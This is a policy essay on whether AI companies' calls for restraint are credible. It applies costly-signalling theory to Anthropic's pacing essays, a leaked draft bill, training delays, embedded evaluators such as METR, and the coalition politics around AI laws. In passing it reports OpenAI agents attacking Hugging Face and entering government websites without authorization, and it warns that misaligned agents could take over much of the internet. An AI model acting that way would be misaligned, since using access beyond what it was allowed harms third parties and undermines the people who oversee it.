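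- Whom does it bind first? A ban on building systems above the present frontier binds the leaders first. A freeze on all development binds everyone at once and preserves the leaders' position. If a rule covers only releases, the leaders may be able to extend their lead in private. Duties with a high fixed cost weigh most on small companies, even when the wording is the same for all.

- Who is exempt? The list should include internal use, products already on sale, government and military projects, open-weight models and companies below a size threshold. An exemption for small companies weakens the claim that incumbents are buying protection, but it also leaves out any small company that builds something dangerous. An exemption for internal use deserves the most suspicion, because it helps whoever already has the strongest unreleased system.

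- What do its backers lose? The comparison should be with the position they would have without the rule, including any speedup they expect from automating their own research. A leader that supports a ban on building anything above its own present level is giving up more than its followers are. If it supports only a general freeze, or a limit on releases that leaves its internal work alone, it may still be right about the danger, but its support is much weaker evidence that it believes its own warnings.

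## How companies and researchers who ask for restraint can be believed

A company that supports a limit on frontier AI may believe its own warnings, or it may want the limit because it would hurt its rivals more than itself. Outsiders can't see the company's motive, but they can see what it gives up. A sacrifice is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company would not make it. In 2026, several AI companies and more than a thousand of their employees acted on their warnings, in ways that ranged from just signing a letter to delaying a new model by six weeks.

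### Why the price of an act matters

The economist Michael Spence set out this logic in 1973, using job applicants as his example. If able people find it easier than others to finish a degree, employers can treat a degree as evidence of ability, even if the course teaches nothing useful. Economists call an act like finishing the degree a costly signal.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a company's sacrifice matters to its credibility. Suppose an observer thinks a company is as likely to be sincere as insincere. Every sincere company would sign a public letter, and so would nine in ten insincere ones, because signing requires almost no sacrifice. A signature therefore raises the observer's estimate that the company is sincere only from 50% to 53%. If the company instead delays its next model by six months, which six in ten sincere companies would do but only one in ten insincere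 ones, the estimate rises to 86%. If it declines to delay, the estimate falls to 31% but not to zero, because four in ten sincere companies would also decline.

How strongly an act of restraint shows sincerity depends on what the company gives up, minus what it gains. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He adds that customers and the media sometimes respond similarly, and offers this as evidence that good practice spreads through the industry. But it also means that visible caution wins Anthropic staff and customers, so an insincere company in its position might do many of the same things.

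The losses that make a company believable can also come at different times. In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways governments make their threats believable, which he called sinking costs and tying hands. A government sinks costs when it pays now and can't get the money back, as when it mobilizes troops. It ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later if it backs down, for example by making a promise that voters would punish it for breaking. An AI company sinks costs when it delays a training run, and it ties its hands when it lets outsiders publish what they find, though only for as long as it can't withdraw the permission.

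### The July letter

*Pacing the Frontier*, which employees signed on 28 July, asks only that the US government support international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to control how fast AI automates its own development. It says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. It adds that competition presses every company and country not to slow down alone.

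The letter had 1,224 signatures the day after it appeared, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* by Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI. By early August it had 1,324, according to Willison (2026). Mowshowitz also cites Andrew Trask, who divided each company's signatures on the first evening by its number of employees on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn |
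|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

These shares probably understate support among researchers, because LinkedIn's headcounts include sales and office staff and because, Mowshowitz thinks, the organizers concentrated on senior people. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Meta's chief scientist and several of Anthropic's co-founders. Most employees at every company did not sign, but the letter had been public for only a few hours when Trask counted, so a missing name is not evidence of opposition.

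Signing was also riskier at some companies than at others. Amodei signed the letter and Anthropic endorsed it, so an employee there risked nothing by signing and may have felt some pressure to. OpenAI also endorsed it, but said pacing would be needed "at some point in the future". Mowshowitz mentions no endorsement from Google or Meta, so signatures from their employees are somewhat better evidence of conviction, although there were fewer of them.

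The signatories had practical reasons for asking for tools rather than a slowdown. Nobody yet knows how to verify that a rival laboratory or another country has slowed down, and working that out in an emergency would be harder. Dean Ball, who had joined OpenAI, wrote that he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that failing to plan how to do it would be negligent. The narrow request also let people sign even if they disagreed about the size of the danger or thought it was too early to act. Mowshowitz suggests that a reference to existing work on monitoring model releases was meant to appeal to the White House.

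Critics replied that the signatories could simply stop. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, mocked the letter in a post that The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) sums up as "Please government, stop the very work I am doing". Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed, wrote that no one in the race is willing to stop unilaterally. A colleague who posts as Vie McCoy praised the letter for asking the government to do something the laboratories can't do on their own.

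That answer explains why one company's halt might achieve little, but not why the signatories did so little themselves. The AI Daily Brief points out that they included co-founders, chief scientists and a chief executive, who had the standing to propose a date, a first draft of criteria or a coalition, but the letter proposed none of these. Two months later OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models without waiting for a treaty. Sinofsky was therefore right that a laboratory can stop some of its work on its own, though a pause at one company doesn't slow the others.

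Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, objected that the letter understated the danger. He wrote that experts disagree about whether the chance that AI destroys civilization is 2 to 20% or more than 90%, and that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed that much about its safety. The letter opens by saying only that a good outcome "is not guaranteed". He also thought "address emerging risks" was ambiguous, because a reader might take it to mean models that break out of a test when a signatory meant human extinction. He would have preferred the letter to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control.

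Mowshowitz agreed with that wording but defended the letter's vagueness as deliberate and correct, because the word "stop" would have driven away many signatories. He may be right about the tactics, but a vaguer letter that more people can sign also reveals less about what each of them believes. The letter is good evidence that over a thousand people inside the industry think it may need to slow down, but poor evidence of how much any of them would give up for that.

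Readers of Mowshowitz's post disagreed about whether the letter would matter in Washington. One, who occasionally speaks to policymakers, wrote that public signals like the letter give officials cover to act on a subject they know little about. Another compared the signatories to the physicists who opposed nuclear weapons but had little political influence despite having built them.

One researcher made a much greater sacrifice than signing a statement. In early September, Jacob Coxon publicly resigned after three years of training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). He left just as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade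 at more than 10%, but stayed. Hubinger may be sincere and think he can do more good inside the company. But an employee who didn't believe in the danger would also stay, so Coxon's resignation gives outsiders stronger evidence of sincerity than Hubinger's estimate does.

### Amodei's September essay

Three days after *Fortune* reported Coxon's resignation, Amodei himself called for slower progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers had no good use for the time. He compares studying the weak models of that time for signs of deception to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models, he says, are capable enough to learn from, and an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

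Amodei had changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to contribute heavily to building its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that was equally misaligned but more capable could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

His plan has three steps:

- Embedded evaluators: every frontier company admits an outside team to check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess the alignment of models and of the training process.
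- Democratic coordination: companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
- Global coordination: democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, starting with those in everyone's interest, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

Anthropic gives up nothing by calling for coordination until somebody else agrees to it, but Amodei immediately committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators, whatever its rivals did. Nolan reports that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without the company's editorial control. The right to publish is the valuable part of the offer, because Anthropic controls the contents of the hundreds of pages it already issues about its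 models. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) singles out Amodei's concession that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

Such an offer would hurt a company with something to hide more than one with good safety practices, which is how a costly signal should work. But Amodei also asked governments to require the same of other companies. If they do, Anthropic will have given up little compared with its competitors, and may gain from having started early.

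Amodei's rivals gave up less by endorsing a slowdown. Altman and Musk responded favorably, but *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) describes what the four leading US companies endorsed that weekend as a "potential pause". Global stock markets dipped on the Monday, so investors took the possibility somewhat seriously. Yet a chief executive who supports a slowdown only if everyone joins can keep training models at full speed until everyone does. The investor Gavin Baker thought Amodei was surely sincere and also thought the proposals would be good for Anthropic's business over the long term. Both can be true, in which case observers can't separate the two motives by looking at actions that require little sacrifice.

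OpenAI went further later in the month, when it paused training of its most advanced models and promised to resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards. It then delayed a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. Both decisions slowed OpenAI down. But it paused training after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without authorization, and it announced the delay a day before AI executives were due to meet Trump. An insincere company under the same pressure might well have done the same to avoid lawsuits or a harsher government response. Anthropic was under less pressure of this kind when it made its offer of evaluators, although Coxon's resignation had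 already put the company in the news that week.

### The draft bill that Anthropic sent to Congress

*Politico* obtained a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had pitched to congressional offices, and published it on 16 October. A text that a company writes privately for legislators is better evidence of its intentions than a public essay, because the company didn't write it to impress the public.

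*Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes a draft that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine companies and their models, and would have 72 hours after an assessment to report any imminent danger. Companies could pay these evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. According to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026), the draft also set thresholds of $500 million in revenue and 10^25 computing operations in training, and would let courts halt a model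 for 45 days. The draft would also override some state AI laws.

Many of the angriest critics were people who normally side with Anthropic. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He argued that the draft could make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is today. The Trump administration restricted Anthropic's own models in 2026 without having to show that mass harm was imminent. If imminent mass harm became the only ground for a block, officials would lose that freedom, and the proof may come too late to help. Hashim also feared that a weak law would use up Congress's willingness to act and prevent a stronger one.

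Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, found the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. Because it would have overridden state laws, he did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing.

Within days, Anthropic promised to revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, explained that the draft put an existing policy framework into legislative language for a few offices that had asked what that would look like. It left out the pacing ideas because they were so new that staff were still deciding whether and how to put them into law. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill shows legislators what it would settle for,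 which sets the starting point for negotiation.

Cimino's explanation is plausible, since staff last edited the draft on 29 September, only 17 days after Amodei's essay. But the framework dates from June, when Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. By his argument, a bill based on the June ideas was already becoming outdated when legislators received it.

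Amodei gave a fuller account on 7 December, after Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote that it was time to judge Anthropic by its actions. Amodei took responsibility for two mistakes. His team should not have packaged the language so that it looked like a complete bill, and it had drafted the section on state laws too broadly. He said he had never read the text because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law, and that if it had been, he would have read every word twice, spent weeks in Washington and probably published it. *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, describes the angry reaction, including from users who asked why the head of a private company was designing American law at all.

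This account is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic said in October, when a spokesperson told *Politico* that the bill represented proposals the company had been advocating since June and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Amodei later described the same document as less than a first draft. He may be telling the truth about his own part in it. But when a company's leader disowns the detail of its lobbying, outsiders have a reason to trust the lobbying documents over the leader's essays.

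The December post also contained evidence in Anthropic's favor. Amodei wrote that in 2024 he personally drafted several alternative structures for SB 1047, a California safety bill that the large AI companies detested, and phoned the governor about it. After California passed a milder law in 2025, Anthropic pressed for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. He believes it also played a key part in passing the country's strongest law, in Illinois. Legislators in those states can confirm or deny these claims, which makes them more useful than a general statement of support.

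It is less clear how much those laws cost Anthropic. Dave Karpf, who studies the public writings of technology executives, argues that Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Such a law would cost Anthropic little and other companies more.

### What Anthropic gave up in November

In his second essay on pacing, published on 30 November, Amodei set out principles for legislation and announced several voluntary actions meant to show that Anthropic believed in those principles. He also reversed the leaked draft's approach to state laws, writing that a federal law should mainly be a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

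The biggest sacrifice was a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining Anthropic's next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's trained parameters from theft and to improve its alignment. No security incident forced the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would be nearly half of it.

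That estimate assumes that Anthropic was otherwise ready to start. A company that is short of chips or still debugging its software could announce the same delay and lose nothing. The estimate also assumes that rivals kept going, but *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a similar step with its next flagship model a few hours later. If both delays are real, each company loses less ground to the other, which is good for safety but makes each delay weaker evidence of sacrifice. Part of the benefit is commercial, because any company wants to protect its most valuable product from theft.

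Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable models. Amodei calls the rule experimental and presents it as a small first step toward a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. If a new model would make that research 50% faster than the previous one does, Anthropic would lose about seven days of progress per model by waiting two weeks. The loss would be much larger if new models doubled or tripled the speed of research. Following the rule would then be a stronger signal, but Anthropic would also be more tempted to drop it.

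The other actions are harder to value. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. The company gives up revenue by doing this, but it can still use the models internally, and limiting only releases may lengthen a leader's advantage. Anthropic also plans to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety, or about 2% of its staff listed on LinkedIn in July. At the $400,000 salary that Karpf has seen advertised for entry-level jobs there, 100 engineers would cost $40 million a year. They would be a useful addition to safety work, but a company hoping to raise $100 billion from investors could afford to spend that much just for the publicity.

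### Whether embedded evaluators can be independent

Only people with inside access can check most of these claims. Deutscher quotes Amodei's view that the public can hardly trust companies' statements about safety without embedded evaluators. The evaluators can therefore make Anthropic's other signals more believable, but only if the public has reason to believe the evaluators.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that it will. He asks who would pay the evaluators, and how much. If they earn as much as Anthropic's engineers, the money will probably come from people with a stake in Anthropic. If they earn a fifth as much as the engineers doing similar work at the next desk, they will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron. The accounting firm audited the energy company while earning large consulting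 fees from it, and approved accounts that hid enormous debts until Enron collapsed in 2001.

The comparison shows a weakness in the leaked bill, which would let a company pay its evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Andersen's audit fee didn't formally depend on a favorable opinion either, but the firm could lose the client by giving an unfavorable one. A rule about fees won't protect an evaluator if the company can replace it with a friendlier one the next year.

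Amodei's example of a suitable evaluator was METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and that investigated the Hugging Face incident. SE Gyges, a critic whom Karpf quotes, objects that METR is not meaningfully independent, has too few staff, and has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. Olson reports that skeptics in the industry also cite many financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic. More generally, safety organizations often employ former staff of the laboratories and accept free use of their models. The ties are also a problem for rival companies, which would have to reveal their secrets to people close to a competitor.

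METR's 20 October review of the misalignment part of Anthropic's risk report is evidence against the first complaint. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

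An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would not have published this review, especially in the weeks before the company sold its shares. METR also could not have written the part about monitoring from the public report alone. It did agree with Anthropic's main conclusion, and a skeptic can still point to that. But an honest evaluator might have agreed too, and METR's reason for agreeing was unflattering to the company.

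The review doesn't resolve Gyges's other complaints. A small group can write a good report on one document and still be unable to follow thousands of experiments at several companies. Anthropic also offered the access voluntarily and could presumably end it. The embarrassment of ending it gives METR some protection, but that embarrassment would be smallest in an emergency, when the company could plead secrecy.

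Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent. In the United States, federal examiners work inside the largest banks throughout the year. The law gives them access, a public agency chooses and pays them, and a bank can't remove examiners whose findings it dislikes. Karpf objects that these supervisors are there only because the government requires them, and that the monitoring would not work without the threat of large fines. He is right about the difference, but it is a reason to make evaluators compulsory rather than do without them.

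Bank supervision also suggests a way to pay evaluators. Some bank regulators fund themselves through compulsory fees on the banks they supervise, but no bank decides which examiner gets the money. Frontier companies could likewise pay into a common fund, while a public body assigns evaluators and bars them from taking a job at a company they have recently examined. High salaries would then be less of a problem, because all the companies would share the cost and none could withhold its payment.

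Making evaluators government employees would not guarantee good judgment. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified serious weaknesses at the bank but had not acted forcefully enough. Bank examiners also keep most of their findings confidential, while Anthropic's evaluators are allowed to publish theirs. The best arrangement would give evaluators both access that a company can't revoke and the freedom to publish.

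### What the stock offering changed

In September Olson reported that Anthropic was expected to seek $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion. Its shares began trading in November, less than two weeks before Amodei's second essay. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but argued that it "clearly takes a back seat" to his commercial ambitions, since he was not worried enough to delay going public. Anthropic was reportedly preparing to tell investors that it could see more than $30 trillion in potential revenue, and a warning that its product may be too powerful to control can sound to investors like advertising.

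Going public gives a company an incentive to hurry that may outlast its present leaders. Outside shareholders expect growth, and employees who hold shares lose money when the company slows down. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets its directors weigh a social mission against profit but does not require them to choose safety over profit.

The same pressure makes later restraint more informative. A delay that lowers the share price costs executives and employees part of their wealth, and everyone can see the price fall. Securities law also punishes a public company for materially misleading investors, so a false claim about a six-week delay would now carry legal risk. The November announcement of the delay was somewhat less informative, though, because Anthropic made it after selling its shares, when bad news could no longer reduce the amount it raised.

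Postponing the offering in September would have been a much stronger signal than anything Anthropic did. It might also have been a mistake by Amodei's reasoning, which is that a cautious company has to stay near the front to influence the others and needs capital to do so. That reasoning is consistent, but it justifies almost any commercial decision, so outsiders can't use it to tell a cautious company from an ambitious one.

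### Ranking the signals

This table ranks the acts by how much confidence each should give an outsider, from most to least. The order is a judgment based mainly on how much the company or researcher gives up.

| Act | Price to someone insincere | Can outsiders check it? | How easy is it to reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resigning publicly from a frontier laboratory | High for one person | Yes | Hard |
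| Lobbying for a strict law that binds one's own company | High, unless the law only requires what the company already does | Yes, if the company publishes what it asks for | Easy before the law passes, hard afterward |
| Giving evaluators access and the right to publish | High for a company with something to hide | Yes, from what they publish | Easy while the access is voluntary |
| Delaying training by six weeks | High if the company was ready to start | Only from inside | The company can't recover lost weeks but can end the delay at any time |
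| Holding back a finished model | Moderate, since internal use can continue | Partly | Easy |
| Waiting 14 days before using a new model in research | Low now, higher as AI speeds up research | Only from inside | Easy |
| Moving 100 engineers to safety | Low | Only from inside | Easy |
| Signing a letter or endorsing a slowdown in principle | Very low | Yes | Easy |

Coxon's resignation ranks first as evidence of belief, but it is evidence of what Coxon believes, and he used it to accuse the companies of recklessness. It therefore doesn't make Anthropic's or OpenAI's promises more believable.

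Evaluators do more to make a company believable than Anthropic's six-week training delay does, even though the delay may have cost more, because the public so far has only Amodei's word for the delay. Anthropic could, at little expense, let its evaluators publish when pretraining was due to start, whether the chips and data were ready, and what staff did during the six weeks. OpenAI could do the same for its own delay.

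Lobbying will soon provide a better test. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that Amodei has said he will personally take part in state and federal campaigns over the coming months. If Anthropic publishes every text it gives to legislators, outsiders can compare those texts with his essays. They could start with the passages on state laws and on who may stop a model, where the October draft and the November essay differed most.

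## Choosing allies and counting what each one costs

Even if a company convinces the public that it is sincere, restricting frontier AI by law takes majorities in both chambers of Congress. Many legislators hear about AI mainly from people with other complaints, such as teachers, pastors, parents and homeowners near data centers. Advocates of a restriction have to decide which of these groups to work with, and each will want something in return.

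### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In early January 2026, about 90 people met at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans without knowing who else would be there. They included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives, Trump supporters, and progressives who had once drafted Bernie Sanders to run for president, according to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026). Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute had invited them after trying out the idea at a smaller meeting in Manhattan. The institute invited nobody from the AI industry. Its futures director, Emilia Javorsky, called this "a very deliberate design choice", because companies had come to dominate similar events through their size and money.

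The guests ratified a text developed in several earlier workshops, and the institute published it on 4 March as *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). It has 33 principles under five headings, although some news reports, including Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), counted 34. The signers include Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders also signed. The institute's announcement, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), named about a dozen prominent endorsers and mentioned more than 100 others. More than 900 people and 300 organizations have now signed. People from the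 industry were not allowed to help draft the text, but they could sign it, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, later did.

Even the least popular principle had the approval of 94% of those at the meeting, so only about five people objected to it. But the institute had chosen the guests, and many of the principles are too general to divide anyone. Hardly anybody favors AI that curtails freedom of speech or deprives children of essential experiences. A statement of principles also doesn't require people with such different politics to agree on who should enforce a rule and what the penalty should be, which would be much harder.

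Four of the 33 principles would directly restrict frontier AI. They are the same conditional ban on superintelligence as in the institute's 2025 statement, an off-switch for powerful systems, independent review before anyone develops highly autonomous ones, and a ban on designs that can replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown. A very broad alliance therefore endorsed a strong demand. But the other 29 principles cover matters such as chatbots for children, privacy, monopoly and legal liability, and an organization that signed because of those has not promised to fight for the restrictions on frontier AI.

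The meeting did introduce people to each other. Catherine Bracy leads TechEquity, which heads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups working on AI rules in California. In *The Critics are Right*, Bracy recalls that she had never met 97% of the people in the room, and that a mother whose child had died after an encounter with a chatbot moved her to tears. But she thinks the text lacks the "narrative coherence" it would need to work as a political statement.

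Organizers have since built on the Declaration. The campaign group Ekō is collecting signatures from the public to deliver to policymakers and company executives (*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 2026). Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, also co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organizations. Its listed projects include coordinating policy work, designing safer AI systems and working with countries other than the United States and China, but none is a campaign for a pause.

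It is much harder to find a law that the Declaration changed. The Sanders–Casar bill of September 2026 would ban superintelligence, but the institute had published the same demand five months before the Declaration. The quickest official response came in Florida, where Governor Ron DeSantis directed state agencies on 9 March to work with the institute on training for crisis counselors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. These measures may help families, but they have almost nothing to do with frontier AI.

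### What each partner brings and asks for

Unions bring members, money and lobbying experience. Randi Weingarten, who heads the American Federation of Teachers, told Nguyen that on its own the union could put only limited pressure on lawmakers, but that lawmakers would get nervous if it joined with other unions, religious organizations and some conservatives. In return, unions want a say over AI at work. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which is separate from the AFL-CIO labor federation, endorsed only the "spirit" of the principles and added eight demands, including stronger bargaining rights, copyright protection and a role for workers in research. A pause would satisfy few of these, because employers could keep automating jobs with the models they already have. Employers and their allies in Congress would resist a bill that strengthened unions. Unions' interests also differ, since construction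 workers earn good wages building data centers.

Religious groups can reach conservative voters who would ignore a union organizer or a computer scientist. Many of these groups want a voice in decisions they see as moral rather than technical. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, has proposed a council where religious Americans could speak to the White House's science adviser (Mitchell, 2026, *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*). A campaign for a pause could support that proposal with little downside. Supporting the Declaration's demand that no AI system ever receive legal personhood would do the campaign more harm, because it would put off researchers who think some future systems might deserve moral consideration.

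Child-safety campaigners have the most persuasive witnesses, and few legislators want to vote against them. They ask for testing of chatbots, limits on emotional manipulation and the right to sue. But other groups want their support too. In January, Leicht (2026), in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, thought that people who wanted to override state AI laws would have their best chance if they attached the override to a child-safety bill, because Democrats would find it hard to refuse. A campaign that had promised to back any child-safety bill could therefore end up backing an override of the state laws on frontier AI.

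Opponents of data centers already turn out in large numbers. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, describe resistance in Maryland, Arizona, North Carolina, Michigan and elsewhere that included both progressives and Trump voters. They also noted in March that the opposition was staying local. Most of these people want cheaper electricity and less damage to their surroundings, and a developer can meet both demands by building somewhere else. A national moratorium on data centers would slow frontier AI, but it would also affect hospitals and shops that use data centers for ordinary computing. It would therefore create opponents that a limit on frontier training would not.

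Right-wing populists could bring Republican votes, which will be scarce in the new Congress. They want to protect jobs and rebuild manufacturing, and many of them want states to remain free to regulate. Tim Estes, founder of a company that aims to use AI to make the internet safer for children, told Mitchell that the populist, pro-family and national-security wings together make up "80% plus" of Trump's base and disagree with the technology investors who want AI to advance as fast as possible. His figure is a guess, and he has an interest in the answer. Republican officials have not acted as if four in five of their voters wanted strict rules. Working with Bannon would also lose support on the left, because some Democrats will refuse to share a platform with him whatever the subject.

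Left-wing populists supply activists and part of the new majority. They want to break up concentrated corporate power, and they describe AI as a project of billionaires. This language appeals to many voters but alienates Republicans who would accept a safety rule but won't join an attack on business. Progressives and people who work on catastrophic risk have also long resented each other. Bracy complains that AI safety groups have more money than the left and "seem to save their harshest critiques for us", but she also criticizes her own side for dismissing AI as fake.

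National-security officials and their allies in Congress can make a restriction look tough instead of timid. They want to keep American chips and models from China. Senator Hawley, for example, has proposed banning trade in AI technology with China and American investment in Chinese AI. They would probably ask for exemptions for military work, and their hostility to China may drive away people who want a treaty with it. Still, toughness and cooperation can sometimes be combined. In September, as Trump met President Xi Jinping, the bipartisan Problem Solvers Caucus (2026) in the House urged him to coordinate with China on testing AI and reporting incidents, and asked for clear consequences for AI-enabled attacks on American infrastructure.

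AI companies bring money and technical knowledge, and their support makes it harder for opponents to call a rule unworkable. But a company may ask for something in return. Anthropic's October draft, for example, would have overridden some state laws. A company's support also repels people who joined a coalition because they distrust the industry. Newsweek reports that Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican who is leaving Congress, responded to Amodei's recent promise to campaign for AI laws by complaining that technology executives write the rules for their own companies and fund the politicians who pass them. The institute avoided this problem by keeping companies out of the New Orleans meeting, but it then had no help from them in turning principles into rules that engineers could follow.

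### Blocking a ban on state AI laws

The alliance of left and right has had its clearest successes in fights over preemption, where a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same matter. In 2025 Republican leaders put a ban on state AI regulation into a large budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, explained the vote by saying that people want AI but also "want to be protected from abuse" (Weigel, 2025, *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*). Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative, opposed a later attempt at preemption because states "must retain the right to regulate".

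The margin overstates how many senators opposed the ban. Ted Cruz, its main champion in the Senate, also voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed and defeat was certain. Still, the result shows that the opponents didn't have to agree on much. Murphy wanted protection from companies and Greene from the federal government, and deleting one provision served both aims.

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn with the annual defense bill and failed. On 11 December 2025 Trump instead signed an executive order directing the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed two White House advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, to recommend a federal law that would override state laws in conflict with the administration's policy. The administration could also withhold federal money from states that regulated AI. DeSantis and Hawley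 both objected. An executive order can't repeal a state law, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, and Leicht notes that experts disputed whether parts of Trump's order were legal. He thought it might still discourage states from acting while the lawsuits went on.

Later attempts offered something in exchange for preemption. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, proposed a single federal rulebook for AI with protections for "children, creators, conservatives, and communities". Estes thought the whole Trump coalition except technology donors could support it. Anthropic's draft proposed giving the government power over the most dangerous models. Such bargains are harder to defeat than a ban on state laws that offers nothing in return, because they give each member of the opposing alliance a different reason to leave.

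A coalition that can block a law may not be able to write one, partly because of the rules of Congress. In the Senate, 41 members can normally stop a bill by refusing to end debate, even if each has a different reason. To pass the bill, 60 have to accept the same text, including who enforces it, which companies it covers and what happens to state laws. Greene's argument for states' rights helped to defeat preemption, but it would be a problem for anyone who wanted a strong new federal agency.

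The Democrats also lost very little by blocking while they were in the minority. Leicht pointed out that they could expect better terms a year later on any law offered in early 2026, and could campaign against the technology industry in the meantime. From January they will control what comes to a vote, so they will find it harder to blame Republicans for inaction.

Small groups of legislators from both parties have written bills on frontier AI, but none has become law, so the left-right alliance has so far shown only that it can block legislation. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes how Representatives Obernolte and Trahan took the provisions on audits and transparency reports for frontier developers out of a larger package, the Great American AI Act, and introduced them separately in July as the FRONTIER Act. The narrower bill gives other legislators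 fewer provisions to dislike, but also fewer reasons to vote for it. Two months later, Trahan, its Democratic sponsor, was still asking House leaders to act (*Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

### Money and the midterms

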